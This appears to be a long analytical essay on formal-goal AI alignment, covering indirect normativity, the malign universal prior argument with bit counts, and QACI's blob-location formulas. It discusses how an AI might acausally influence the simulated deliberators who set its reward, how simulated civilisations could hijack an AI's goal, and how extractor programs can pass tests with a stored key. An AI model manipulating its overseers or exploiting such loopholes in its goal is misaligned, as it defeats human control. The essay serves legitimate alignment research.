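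An extra recorded answer at 12 metres is of limited help, because a program can store exceptions. With a long record, a better model of the person gives a shorter program only if listing the exceptions would take more bits than the better model adds. For example, a faithful model might be 10,000 bits longer than a crude imitation that gets one yes-or-no answer in a thousand wrong. Over a million answers, the imitation makes about 1,000 mistakes, which take about 11,400 bits to list efficiently, so the program with the faithful model is shorter. Over half a million answers, the list takes only about 5,700 bits, and the program with the imitation is shorter.

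More data of the same kind will not correct an imitation that goes wrong only in situations the record never covers. Recording the engineer's brain activity as well as the answers could help, because a program that reaches the same answers by a different route will usually get the brain activity wrong. If detailed scans force the program to reproduce the reasoning about foundations, it has a good chance of getting 12 metres right as well. How detailed the scans would have to be is an empirical question that cannot be settled by mathematics in the goal.

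### The simplest source may be a whole universe

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, published four months before his goal, Christiano (2011) pointed out a difficulty with defining people this way. If our universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best description of a person's behaviour will consist mostly of the description of the universe, with no separate description of the person.

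The earlier estimate for a file on a disk suggests why. Based on rough guesses, the universe program and the extractor together came to about two million bits. A free-standing model of a brain would probably take many more, because it has to contain a lifetime of memories. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* similarly argues that a program simulating the entire universe is likely to be shorter than one simulating Earth, because the universe had simpler initial conditions and the prior doesn't depend on running time. Picking out one human is easier in a local simulation built around that human, but this may shorten the program by comparatively little.

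A program that simulates a universe containing the engineer works as well as a model of the engineer only if it passes new inputs on to them. It can fit the record without doing so, because the engineer's answers to the recorded questions are already part of our universe's history. The program can ignore its inputs and read the answers off in order. When T shows its first screen, the program ignores that too and outputs whatever the engineer's brain did after the recording ended. A program that writes the new screen into the simulated brain fits the record no better and needs extra instructions, so it gets less weight.

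Random questions might solve this in a universe with real randomness. Suppose the designers choose the questions with 10,000 quantum coin tosses. A program that ignores its inputs now has to contain the results of the tosses, which adds 10,000 bits to its length, because they don't follow from the laws or the starting state. A program that uses its inputs can get the results from them, so it is shorter overall if its extra instructions take fewer than 10,000 bits. But in a deterministic universe the tosses follow from the starting state, so the remedy fails in the case that Christiano described.

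The 2011 post also considers an agent with far greater resources that simulates the person and secretly controls their surroundings, thereby controlling what the definition returns. This is an early version of the problem of malign hypotheses, and Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* credits Christiano with observing it. He thought a different measure of complexity might deal with some of these hazards, but saw no ready solution to all of them.

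### A person with an infinitely fast computer

Even a perfect model of the engineer would be in a situation no real engineer has faced. One commenter imagined being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer a single moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years, anyone might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite, and an exact simulation of their brain would do the same.

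Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could make themselves comfortable. But he added that the person would soon realise they were hypothetical, and that in their position he would expect to change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. That seems worse than boredom, because it changes the judgement the designers wanted to use, and it would affect anyone who thinks clearly about their situation. Another commenter said that people's real values may be largely selfish, in which case the deliberators could have the AI look after their simulated selves rather than biological humans. Choosing an unselfish person would help, but only if they remained unselfish throughout.

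Some people doubted that the deliberation would make progress. The person would have complete control of their surroundings, so they could invent an attractive companion and put off the work indefinitely. Small early decisions about the environment could also have large effects on later ones. A commenter thought no single person could recreate other people, organise them into a productive society and keep everybody's values from drifting, all at the same time.

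The person could also make the computer hang by typing a program that never stops, and then no number would ever come out. Christiano was willing to have T interrupt anything that ran for, say, a million years, but only to protect beginners, because he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations eventually. A commenter suggested keeping the time limit and giving T an extra instruction that reports whether any given program will stop. No real computer can have such an instruction, but T can because it exists only in a definition. With this instruction added, the number would be somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

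Another worry is that the deliberators might approve a future that only looks good. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which Christiano's proposal partly inspired, describes a future that resolves every doubt an inspector has, while an AI hides unlimited suffering in details too complex for the inspector to examine. Searching more futures increases the danger because it makes finding such a world more likely. Although unlimited computing power lets the deliberators inspect each future more closely, it also lets them search more futures.

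Some critics thought the approach evaded the question. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that Christiano formalised how to outsource value extrapolation safely to simulated humans, but not how to do the extrapolation. It proposes that researchers identify the human decision procedure, idealise it by its own criteria and give the result to an AI. When he announced the post, Christiano had defended outsourcing on the grounds that, with catastrophe threatening, it made sense to concentrate on avoiding death and leave as much philosophy as possible to someone on a more relaxed schedule. This is hard to fault as a division of labour, but it means the definition of the person has to be right before anybody has done the philosophy.

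### Whether the AI can influence its judges

The longest dispute in the comments, in which Wei Dai took part, was about the number. The AI is supposed to influence it by behaving well in our world. But if the deliberators' calculations depend on the AI's program, the AI might influence the number in other ways, for instance by leading the deliberators to define success as something easy to achieve. The objector called this acausal control because no signal passes from the AI to the deliberators. The deliberators only work out what the AI would do, and the AI chooses its behaviour with that in mind. At first the objector thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

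Another commenter answered that the AI has no such influence if the deliberators never consider it. The commenter said they should take no outside input and should refuse to run the AI inside their simulation, as they should with any other dangerous AI. The objector agreed that this was a good point.

It cannot be the whole answer, because if the deliberators never find out what the AI does, they submit the same number whatever it does, and the AI has no reason to keep the gate shut. Christiano said that once the deliberators are powerful enough, they let the AI in to control it. They can watch it reasoning about them before they decide on its reward.

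The commenters then distinguished between influencing the final number, which the AI must be able to do, and influencing the people who decide how to calculate it, which it must not. In the dam example, the deliberators would settle the rule "0.9 for shut, 0.1 for open" before looking at the AI, then simulate it. This works if they can write a complete rule without knowing anything about the AI. If they want to study it first, perhaps because they suspect it of finding loopholes, their rule depends on what they see, and the AI gets a chance to influence the rule. One commenter read Christiano as treating the distinction as a precaution that the deliberators could relax once they understood the theory well enough. The formula would then not guarantee safety, which would depend on the deliberators' judgement about when they are ready, though this may be no worse than leaving safety to the designers.

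One commenter suggested thinking of the arrangement as a trade. The AI has power in our world but cares only about a number in the deliberators' world. The deliberators control that number and care about our world, so the AI makes our world a good one and they give it a high score in return. However, *an argument against indirect normativity* raises the possibility that a distant agent could threaten an AI with such a goal. A commenter there agrees that blackmail could give the attacker control of the AI, but says the same is true of any AI that reasons this way and was not designed to resist threats, whether or not its goal is indirect. This reply is fair, but it does not remove the weakness.

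### From a formal goal to approval

Christiano later proposed doing without a goal of this kind. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his description of an approval-directed agent, Arthur, and his human overseer, Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur doesn't pursue distant outcomes of his own, and in chess he might miss a good move because Hugh can't see why it is good. Christiano expected this behaviour to have most of the benefits of pursuing a goal, while being easier to define and less sensitive to errors.

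Hugh's considered rating is still a counterfactual, so Arthur needs some idea of who Hugh is and how he thinks. But Arthur can ask Hugh about one action today and do better tomorrow. The 2012 goal depends on identifying the person correctly from a fixed record and then predicting them through what may be centuries of reflection.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* retains the idea of idealised reflection. It defines the value of a world, rather than of a bare number, as how good the writer would judge it to be after such reflection. The essay then argues that people can also delegate to an AI the question of how its actions affect that value. By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, looking for ways to align future machine learning systems with human interests.

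## Worlds whose inhabitants imitate our data

The extractor and the recorded person both depend on the assumption that the simplest source of some data is the one the designers meant. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this assumption probably fails for the universal prior. If people use the prior for an important decision, he thinks most of the weight may go to short programs containing civilisations, some of which have worked out what data we hold and produce the same data to influence whoever relies on the prior. Such a program is called a malign hypothesis.

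The alignment researcher Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He starts with an invented programming language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call a command that runs ordinary Python, so the program loses any safety feature that Python lacks. Xu fears that the shortest description of our data may be similarly indirect, with a program simulating a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, rather than simulating a person or our universe directly.

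### The argument, step by step

1. Some very short programs compute lawful universes in which intelligent life evolves and gradually takes control of its surroundings.
2. Some of these civilisations want to influence other universes, and realise that people there may base important decisions on the universal prior.
3. They can work out what data those people hold, write the same data somewhere in their own universe, and continue the data in whatever way suits them.
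4. Describing their universe and the place where they write takes fewer bits than describing our universe and the place where our data really are.
5. Most of the weight that remains after a comparison with the data therefore belongs to their programs, and their continuation decides the outcome.

The second step requires the inhabitants to have a motive. Christiano illustrates one with a story in which a civilisation discovers that a Turing machine with only 22 states can produce its entire physics. The civilisation takes this as a hint that it may exist inside somebody's definition of a universal prior, and it devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to influencing whoever defined it. Even if only one such civilisation in a hundred tries this, the imitation loses only about seven bits.

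To explain the third step, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Humans could control its output by moving iron, but they would gain very little influence because the program is long and has hardly any weight. A civilisation that wanted more influence would write in places that take few bits to describe, and could use many of them at once.

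Xu argues that a program that copies our data and then departs from them doesn't need extra code for the departure, so the departure doesn't make it longer than a program that simply continues the data. The program contains only some laws and a starting state, and the inhabitants' plan to depart from the data follows from these.

### Counting the bits

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. He allows four bytes for the rule in a convenient language, eight for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square, and two for which cell to read and when. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable and says he is no expert on starting patterns. For comparison, he guesses that the observations behind an important decision contain at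 least a million bytes.

That comparison is too favorable to the imitators because it ignores that they also have to single out our data from everything else they could copy. The table gives a fuller count for the designers' one-gigabyte file. *L* is the length of the program for our universe, and *R* is the length of the instructions for reading a disk. The figures for the imitation are illustrative guesses, partly based on Xu's.

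| What the description has to specify | Our world | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| The imitators' universe and output place | none | 128 |
| That they make the attempt (1 in 1,000) | none | 10 |
| Our universe | *L* | *L* − 20 |
| Which data in it | 817 | 30 |
| How to read the disk | *R* | 0 |
| Total | *L* + 817 + *R* | *L* + 148 |

The imitators choose universes to copy with roughly the probabilities our prior gives them, so a description of our data that goes through the imitators must also include the bits that pick out our universe. It needs slightly fewer of these bits than our prior would require, because the imitators need to care only about people whose universal machine makes the imitators' own universe short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion qualifies, which would save 20 to 30 bits.

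The imitators save more bits on the address. Our file needs the full 817-bit address, whereas the imitators choose only among data that matter to somebody's decision. If our universe contains a billion such cases, choosing one takes 30 bits. The imitators find these cases by simulating our universe, which adds nothing to the length of the program.

The largest reduction in complexity probably comes from how the data is written to the disk. As Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the laws of physics may be short and elegant, but the translation from quantum fields to what a camera records is extremely complex. The imitators avoid this translation by writing plain ones and zeros.

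The imitation is shorter by *R* + 669 bits. Even if reading the disk took no instructions, the imitation would have 2⁶⁶⁹ times the weight of the truth. If the imitators' universe takes 8,000 bits, the top of Xu's range, the imitation still outweighs the truth whenever *R* is more than 7,203 bits. The result therefore depends mainly on whether locating and reading our own data really takes so many bits, and not much on the Game of Life estimate.

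### Why more data do not help

A correspondence measure based on resemblance is poorly suited to rejecting these worlds, because their inhabitants have made them resemble ours. The extractor finds the right file, and the copy passes the bit-changing test and the running-time limit, as any detailed simulation of the Earth would. Requiring a second file or a photograph doesn't help, since imitators who have found the designers' office in a simulation can copy everything in it.

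In the dam example with the rainfall record and the photograph, opening the gate scored 0.105 and keeping it shut scored 0.30. We can add a fourth hypothesis, *Stage*, with a weight of 0.25. (The weights then add up to more than one, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) The makers of this world have copied both records perfectly, so its correspondence is 1.0, and they have populated the valley with residents who give opening a 1 and keeping shut a 0. Opening now scores 0.355, which is higher than the 0.30 for keeping the gate shut.

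In ordinary prediction, imitators have to predict how the data continue and at some point predict wrongly. The researcher John Wentworth, reviewing Xu's post, argues that this limits them, because with enough data the universal prior predicts as well as the best computable method, so imitators who keep departing from the truth lose their weight. He adds that this guarantee fails in worlds whose behaviour depends on the predictor. Christiano replies that imitators can behave perfectly until they recognise an important decision on which nobody will get feedback.

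A formal goal is a decision of that kind, because the data are fixed before the AI starts and nobody can compare the verdicts in the formula with the right ones afterwards. Xu also discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the universal prior to construct a goal that controls the whole future. Xu expects the resulting goal to represent some simulated universe instead of us, because no decision would be more worth influencing.

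### What the imitators can know and compute

Nobody inside a universe can see which part of it a program outputs. One critic argued this to Christiano using the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants can't tell which of the 3⁸⁰ combinations is in force, so they would be altering their world blindly. If they believed their existence depended on matching somebody's data, the safest course would be to alter nothing.

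Christiano answered that such a civilisation doesn't care about any particular machine. Its history appears in countless programs that differ only in what they output, and it wants as many of them as it can influence to output the right string. This answer is especially strong when applied to an extractor measure, which adds up the weights of all extractors. Some extractor reads any place the imitators might write, so they only have to choose a place that a short extractor reads. Even a blind guess in the critic's example would take 127 bits, far fewer than the 669 in the table.

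*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so nobody in a computable universe can use it or simulate someone else using it. The imitators could instead study people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is slow. Also, if the substitute includes the imitators' universe among its hypotheses, their simulation of its user contains a slower simulation of themselves. By the time they see which of their actions the user reads, they have already taken that action.

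A commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the officials without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist accepted that idealised theories can be useful but doubted this one, because in a system that refers to itself, a small approximation error can change the whole outcome, much as the thin layer of air around a wing changes the forces on it.

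This objection is serious if somebody runs the prior to make forecasts. It is weaker against a formal goal, because the goal's designers never compute the prior. They sit in an ordinary office and write down a formula that refers to it. Imitators can simulate that office, read the formula and copy the file. The imitators still have to judge whether their copy would get enough weight to be worth the effort, but they can do this with a rough count of bits.

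The effort of imitating our data may be enormous. Xu treats the effort of simulation as largely fixed, so a civilisation could spread it over many universes that it wants to influence. He concedes that the effort grows if the target depends on precise historical details, as the contents of a gigabyte file do. However, civilisations would have to be extremely reluctant for this to matter. If imitations have 1,000 times the weight of the truth, they hold 99.9% of the total, and they would still hold 99.8% if half of the civilisations gave up.

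### Penalising slow programs

One possible cause of the problem is that the universal prior ignores running time. Schmidhuber (2002) had already objected, for other reasons, that the prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. As Xu describes this speed prior, it adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so doubling the time halves the weight. Before a world's inhabitants can imitate our data, life has to evolve there, work out its physics and simulate other universes, all of which adds to the running time.

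But our universe is also slow to compute. A program that has to compute every point in the history of the observable universe separately takes about 2⁸¹⁷ steps, so the speed prior penalizes it by 817 bits. If imitators repeat the whole calculation inside their own world, their penalty is those 817 bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the slowdown. A slowdown by a factor of 10³⁰ adds about 100 bits. The slowdown would have to be a factor of about 10²⁰¹ to cancel a lead of 669 bits.

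Designers could make the penalty steeper. If the weight fell with the hundredth power of the running time, a slowdown by a factor of just over 100 would cancel the same lead. This works only if the imitation is slower than the true program. The imitators need to get only one file right, so they may be able to leave out distant galaxies that the true program has to compute. If that makes their program faster, a steeper penalty helps them. Nobody knows how to determine how much they could leave out without changing a single bit of the file, so it is unclear whether a run-time penalty would favor the true program or the imitation.

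Xu also mentions the researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs can be malign. A fast way to classify pictures may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Requiring the search to find a fast network can add more search time than the faster network saves, so a program that is fast overall may contain slow parts. In her review of the post, Kosoy adds that a capable AI can reason about likely simulators in general terms without simulating any of them. She expects the problem to affect any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations of its observations, whether or not its prior penalises computation time.

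### Rival imitators and awkward targets

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, one might hope that their efforts cancel out. Some would want the gate open and others would want it shut. If the two sides balanced, the imitations would add equal amounts to both scores and leave the choice to the real residents. Civilisations that foresaw this might not bother trying.

Such a balance is unlikely, because a universe's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. If the simplest universe containing imitators takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the next simplest, it has about a million times the influence. The civilisations may also care about different decisions, so their efforts might not cancel out. And Xu points out that 100 rival universes of equal weight could share the resources if each made its attempt with a 1% chance, which would give each a hundredth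 of the resources on average. They could also agree on a joint aim without communicating, if each can predict how the others reason. The argument that rivals would cancel out seems to be the weakest of the replies.

Xu also considers making ourselves harder to target by letting precise historical data determine which universal machine the prior uses. Imitators would then struggle to know whether their universe has a short description on our machine. In the table, however, this removes only the discount of 20 bits. He also imagines all civilisations coming to distrust the prior and no longer using it, leaving nobody to influence. But a designer who put the universal prior into a formal goal would still be using it, which would make imitation worthwhile.

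### Is this only the usual doubt about being simulated?

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior distracts from the main point. He describes an honest oracle, a machine that only makes predictions. Humans ask it whether they would later be happier with a decision to fight some hostile aliens or to surrender to them. Ordinary calculation favours fighting, but the oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many low-compute simulations, whose makers reward answers that serve their own values. It estimates that those values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, so it recommends surrender.

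Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for a probability instead of weighting each possibility by how much depended on the decision. Far more depends on it in a real universe than in a short simulation, so a person can believe that simulators exist and still ignore them when making decisions. Matolcsi gives a decent chance to being in a simulation that will end when he finishes his post, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. He still wouldn't take a $100 bet on seeing the message, because money is worthless in a world that is about to end.

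This is good advice for someone who already knows what they value. In a formal goal, an action's score in each world lies between 0 and 1, whatever the world's size, so the designers would have to add a factor for the stakes. Even if 10⁸⁰ times as much depended on the decision in our world as in the imitation (roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe), that factor would offset only 266 of the 669 bits. The imitators could also design their world so that the formula gives it a large factor, and Matolcsi grants that some simulations may really be very large.

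Designers could instead exclude simulations, but it is hard to define a simulation mathematically without excluding our world or leaving gaps. Christiano raised a deeper problem in reply to Kosoy. An agent with a fixed utility function can use the prior only to predict the effects of its actions, and can give little weight to worlds where those actions hardly matter. But if the prior also helps to define the utility function, for instance by identifying a human and learning what that human wants, the imitators can attack the definition. If they succeed, they determine what matters to the agent, and the policy of ignoring them never takes effect.

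Much of the imitators' advantage comes from the rules that translate a world into the AI's observations. Kosoy would instead use a theory that describes the world from outside, without such rules, so that imitators no longer have an enormous advantage. She accepts that some malign hypotheses would survive, but thinks an AI could deal with them by acting only when it is confident enough. Christiano doubted that this suffices, because such thresholds stop working once the malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. Both QACI and PreDCA include further tests intended to stop imitators from taking over the goal.

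### Where the disagreement now lies

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) becomes more sympathetic to the argument because of a flaw in the universal prior. Anything that reasons about our universe is inside that universe, but the prior does not favour worlds that contain a computer doing this reasoning. He thinks an attacker could exploit this mistake, though he still has many reservations. A commenter on the post remains unconvinced and expects the argument to fail when someone tries to formalise it. The commenter adds that any real machine would have to use an approximation of the prior, to which the argument may not apply. This point is less reassuring for a goal that refers to the exact prior.

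Hardly anyone disputes that short programs can contain civilisations, but those civilisations' motive for imitating our data is more doubtful. Christiano called this motive his main uncertainty. He pointed out that the argument doesn't require anyone to run these universes, since people may only reason about them. The inhabitants gain something only if they choose their actions with that reasoning in mind. If few agents think this way, the imitations lose some weight, and if none do, the argument fails.

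The other open question is how many bits the true hypothesis needs to locate our data in our universe. Christiano's critic proposed that a program could pick out "data that matter to an important decision" without relying on a civilisation to do it. The critic guessed that this would take about 30 bits, compared with 96 for a civilisation that evolves, guesses the output place, imitates the data and then departs from them. The same program could extract our data from our own universe, which would shorten the true hypothesis by as much as it shortens the imitation. By the table's figures, the true hypothesis would then be the shorter one if finding and reading important data took fewer than 118 bits, on top of the 30 for choosing among them. Christiano thought it implausible that specifying important data could be the simpler option. A civilisation can write its message wherever is easiest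 to describe, such as in the highest-energy events in its universe or in the sequence that occurs most often, and he expected some such place always to be simpler to specify than importance.

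## Finding a known file in a mathematical universe

QACI also uses a file to find our world, but Leake and Persson add a condition to the extractor rule. The program that reads the file must be paired with a second program that can replace the file with any other of the same length. They need to replace the file because the goal depends on what people would have written if it had contained a question. The condition also excludes programs that print the right data regardless of what the world contains, as the bit-changing test for extractors does.

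The file, called a blob, is a long bitstring stored on a real computer. Leake understood Kosoy's PreDCA to search the universe for programs that take in information and return a way of acting, and she wanted to search for something less abstract. A commenter on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* compares this with telling an AI to maximise diamonds. The designers would have to define a diamond in terms that hold up whatever physics turns out to be, which the commenter considers harder than alignment itself. A bitstring, by contrast, is already a mathematical object. The drawback is that the designers give power to the person whose computer holds the blob.

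Leake has in mind a random file of several gigabytes, which is unlikely to exist anywhere else. In the full mathematics, the file must be longer than 2³¹ bits (about 268 megabytes) because the answer has the same length as the file and must contain a signature of that size.

*QACI the problem of blob location* describes the desired result as a weighted list of possible locations for the file, each with a way of replacing the file there. One location might have a 40% chance of being correct, another 25%, and so on. To produce such a list, the goal needs a model of worlds and a test for whether a world contains the file.

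### World-states and their weights

A world-state is the complete state of a described world, or of one quantum branch of it, at one moment. Leake and Persson start with a countable set of world-states and a distribution over the possible initial ones. An initial state also contains the laws that determine what follows. A function then takes any state in a universe and assigns weights to the states that come after it.

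They sketch one way to fill this in, using a universal quantum Turing machine. A world-state consists of the machine's tape contents, internal state and head position. An initial state is a tape with a program on it. They weight the program by reading the tape as a binary number *N* and dividing by (*N* + 1)². Each extra bit roughly doubles *N*, so it divides the weight by about four, whereas the universal prior would divide it by two.

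The machine is quantum so that it can carry all the branches of a world at once instead of computing them in turn. Each state has an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size serves as a probability. In simplified notation, the weight of ω₂ as a future of ω₁ is:

W(ω₁, ω₂) = *c* × Σ *q*(*m*) × *q*(*k*) × *p*(ω₁ after *m* steps) × *p*(ω₂ after *m* + *k* steps)

The sum runs over all *m* and *k*. Each *p* is a squared amplitude calculated from the start of the universe. The function *q*(*n*) is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)², and *c* makes the weights of all the states in the universe add up to one.

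Physics normally uses real numbers, which no machine of this kind can store exactly. Leake proposes running the universe for one step at one bit of precision, then for two steps at two bits, and so on. This eventually computes anything a finite distance from the start so precisely that nobody inside could notice the difference. She is less sure of the rest of the sketch and asks for help from someone who knows more physics.

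One fault in the formula is that it never checks whether ω₁ leads to ω₂. It measures only how readily the universe's starting state leads to ω₁, and how readily the starting state leads to ω₂ some steps later. Suppose a quantum coin toss splits the world at step 5. The formula then counts the state with heads at step 6 as a past of the state with tails at step 7. In the many-worlds interpretation, a world at a given moment has a single past and many futures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* explains, so the state with heads is not in the past of the state with tails.

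The same fault leaves some states without any future. If the universe never reaches a state, that state's *p* is zero at every step, even when the laws determine what would follow from it. This is a problem for a goal that depends on replacing a file and seeing what happens next. Dropping the first *p* and calculating the second from ω₁ rather than from the start of the universe would fix both problems.

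### A two-bit file in the Game of Life

Leake uses the Game of Life, which Xu also used, to explain the search for a file. At each step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, an off cell switches on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off. Here is a universe that starts with four on cells in a row, with 1 for on and 0 for off. All the cells outside this grid stay off for ever.

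| Row | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0000 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Middle | 1111 | 0110 | 1001 |
| Bottom | 0000 | 0110 | 0110 |

The file to find is 01. A program *f* reads the first two cells of the top row and returns those two bits and the rest of the state, which Leake and Persson call τ (tau). At moment 1, the two bits are 01 and τ is 10 0110 0110.

A second program, *g*, takes τ and any two bits and rebuilds a complete state. The lower rows stay as they were, and only the top row depends on the bits:

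| Bits given to *g* | New top row | What *f* then reads |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0010 | 00 |
| 01 | 0110 | 01 |
| 10 | 1010 | 10 |
| 11 | 1110 | 11 |

The round-trip condition requires *f*, when run on a state rebuilt by *g*, to return the bits *g* inserted and the same τ. It must hold for every possible file of that length, and here it holds for all four. A program that always returned 01 would fail for the other three files.

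The idea goes back to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, in which a "carver" splits the world into a piece of data and everything else. The sketch ignores the complexity of everything else, because otherwise the size of the universe would count against finding anything in it. It also warns that an extractor might return garbage from an altered world, and that this garbage could drown out the correct results. The round-trip condition prevents this for the states that *g* builds, but it does not guarantee that those states make physical sense.

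### Weighting the pairs

Many pairs of programs pass, so the location function, Loc, weights them. For a file *b* and a distribution δ over the states of a universe, the total weight is:

Loc(*b*) = Σ K(*f*, *g*) × δ(ω) × average over *b′* of [S(ω, *g*(*b′*, τ)) / *R*]

The sum covers all pairs that always halt and pass the round trip, and ω is the state in which *f* finds the file. The average covers every possible replacement *b′*. Leake and Persson's Loc keeps the replacement functions separate because the goal uses them later, but its values add up to this number.

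**K(*f*, *g*)** is a simplicity weight on *f* and *g* together. If they work as intended, both need instructions that describe how a disk stores bits, and the joint weight counts those instructions only once. Separate searches can also share instructions, so finding a second file on the same laptop takes little more than a new date and a new range of memory.

***R*** is the number of steps that *g* takes to insert a replacement plus the number that *f* takes to read it back. The penalty is mild, since a hundred billion steps, enough to go through a gigabyte file several times, adds about 37 bits.

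**S** compares the possible pasts of ω and the rebuilt state. When a character in the dialogue remarks that the round trip seems circular, Leake grants that it may leave *f* and *g* too much freedom. In the Game of Life, for example, *g* could turn the whole grid upside down whenever the new file isn't 01, and switch on a distant cell as a signal for *f* to turn it back. The round trip would succeed, but the new world would have little to do with the old one. For each possible earlier state, S therefore multiplies the weight with which it leads to ω by the weight with which it leads to the rebuilt state, then adds up the products. Leake agreed with a commenter that this is something like a dot product.

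In the small universe above, only the version with 01 occurs. The other three have no past, so S is zero for them and the average is a quarter of the value for 01. In any universe without randomness, only one of the 2ⁿ versions of an *n*-bit file has a past, so the average is that version's value of S divided by 2ⁿ.

*QACI the problem of blob location* suggests a way round this. If quantum coin tosses determined the file, replacing it might only mean finding the branch where the tosses came out differently. Every version of the file would then have both a past and a future, even under the faulty formula.

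The last part is the choice of ω. A given *f* may find the file in many states, and Loc keeps only those with the highest weight in δ. Leake wants this to select the earliest match, even if an AI or anyone else later fills the universe with copies of the file.

Loc does not always select the earliest occurrence of the file. The file 01 appears in the state at moment 1 and again in the final state, which lasts from moment 2 onwards. If each moment counts as one step, the state at moment 1 has a weight of 0.15, while the final state has 0.24 because it includes the weight of every later moment. Loc therefore selects the final state. A quantum machine cannot settle permanently into a final state because its steps are reversible, but its highest-weight state still need not be the earliest. The rule also applies to only one pair of programs at a time. If a forger puts the file somewhere else,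 a different *f* finds it there, and the original does not exclude that match.

### A stored key fits any blank space

Another way to pass the round trip uses exclusive-or and requires no file. Exclusive-or compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying it twice with the same key restores the original bits.

At moment 0, the first two cells of the top row are blank. Let *f* contain the key 01 and return the exclusive-or of the key and the cells. Since the cells are 00, it returns 01, exactly the file the search is for. Let *g* combine each new file with the key before writing it:

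| Bits given to *g* | Cells that *g* writes | What *f* then reads |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 00 | 01 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |

All four succeed, although the universe at moment 0 contains no trace of the file. Any stretch of blank cells would work, and almost all of the quantum Turing machine's tape is blank.

To avoid a related problem, Leake rejected a version in which *f* and *g* could use the designers' reference data without it counting toward their complexity, because the programs could then return the data as constants instead of finding them in the world. The round trip rules out programs that only return a constant, but a program can still pass by using the constant as a key. An extractor can pass the bit-changing test suggested earlier in the same way. It can simulate our universe internally, take the file from the simulation, and use it as a key to some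 blank space, so that changing a bit of that space changes the output.

If anything stops the trick, it is the penalty for the key's length. For a random file, the key is as long as the file, and *f* has to contain it. (Weighting *f* and *g* separately would not penalize the key twice, because *f* can pass it to *g* inside τ, which carries no penalty.) But a random file also brings a large penalty for the honest pair, since the file exists in only one branch out of an enormous number.

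Leake and Persson do not compare these two bit counts, so the estimate below is not theirs. It assumes that the file has eight billion bits, each from a fair quantum coin toss, and that nothing else in the universe is random. It also assumes that each possible file corresponds to one state, that these states have equal weight, and that the honest *g* also adjusts any traces that the tosses left elsewhere, such as heat in the disk drive. The false pair uses a blank stretch in a state before the tosses. The estimate leaves out laws, addresses and running times, because they probably take millions of bits rather than billions.

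The penalty for the key's length depends on the simplicity weight. Leake and Persson suggest one in which a program of length ℓ that finishes after *t* steps contributes 1/(2^ℓ × (*t* + 1))². They allow any bitstring to be a program, so they need the square to keep the total finite. The square also makes each extra bit divide the weight by four, so an eight-billion-bit key carries a penalty of 16 billion bits. A prefix-free weight instead relies on the earlier rule that no program may be the beginning of another. Each extra bit then divides the weight by two, and the penalty is eight billion bits.

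We first count only the weights of the programs and the matching state. The honest pair stores no key, but its branch adds eight billion bits. The false pair's branch adds none, because every branch shares the state before the tosses. With the suggested weight, the honest pair therefore has an advantage of eight billion bits. With the prefix-free weight, the two are equal.

Comparing pasts changes the result. For the honest pair, S multiplies the weight of the real branch by the weight of a branch with another file, which adds a penalty of 16 billion bits. Averaging adds no further penalty, because every replacement gives the same value. For the false pair, the matching state is certain to occur. The rebuilt states have a combined weight of at most about one, so averaging over all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ replacements adds a penalty of eight billion bits.

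| Cost in billions of bits | Honest pair | Blank space and key |
|---|---|---|
| Key, suggested weight | 0 | 16 |
| Key, prefix-free weight | 0 | 8 |
| Matching state | 8 | 0 |
| Comparison of pasts | 16 | 8 |
| **Total, suggested weight** | 24 | 24 |
| **Total, prefix-free weight** | 24 | 16 |

With the complete formula, the honest pair at best ties with the false pair, and with prefix-free weights it loses by eight billion bits. If they tie, the smaller terms decide the result, and they probably favour the key. The honest pair has to describe our universe's laws and the way a disk stores data. If each description takes a million bits, as guessed earlier, the suggested weights turn the two into a penalty of four million bits. The false pair can use the blank tape of a much simpler universe. Repairing the formula for later states would not change these totals.

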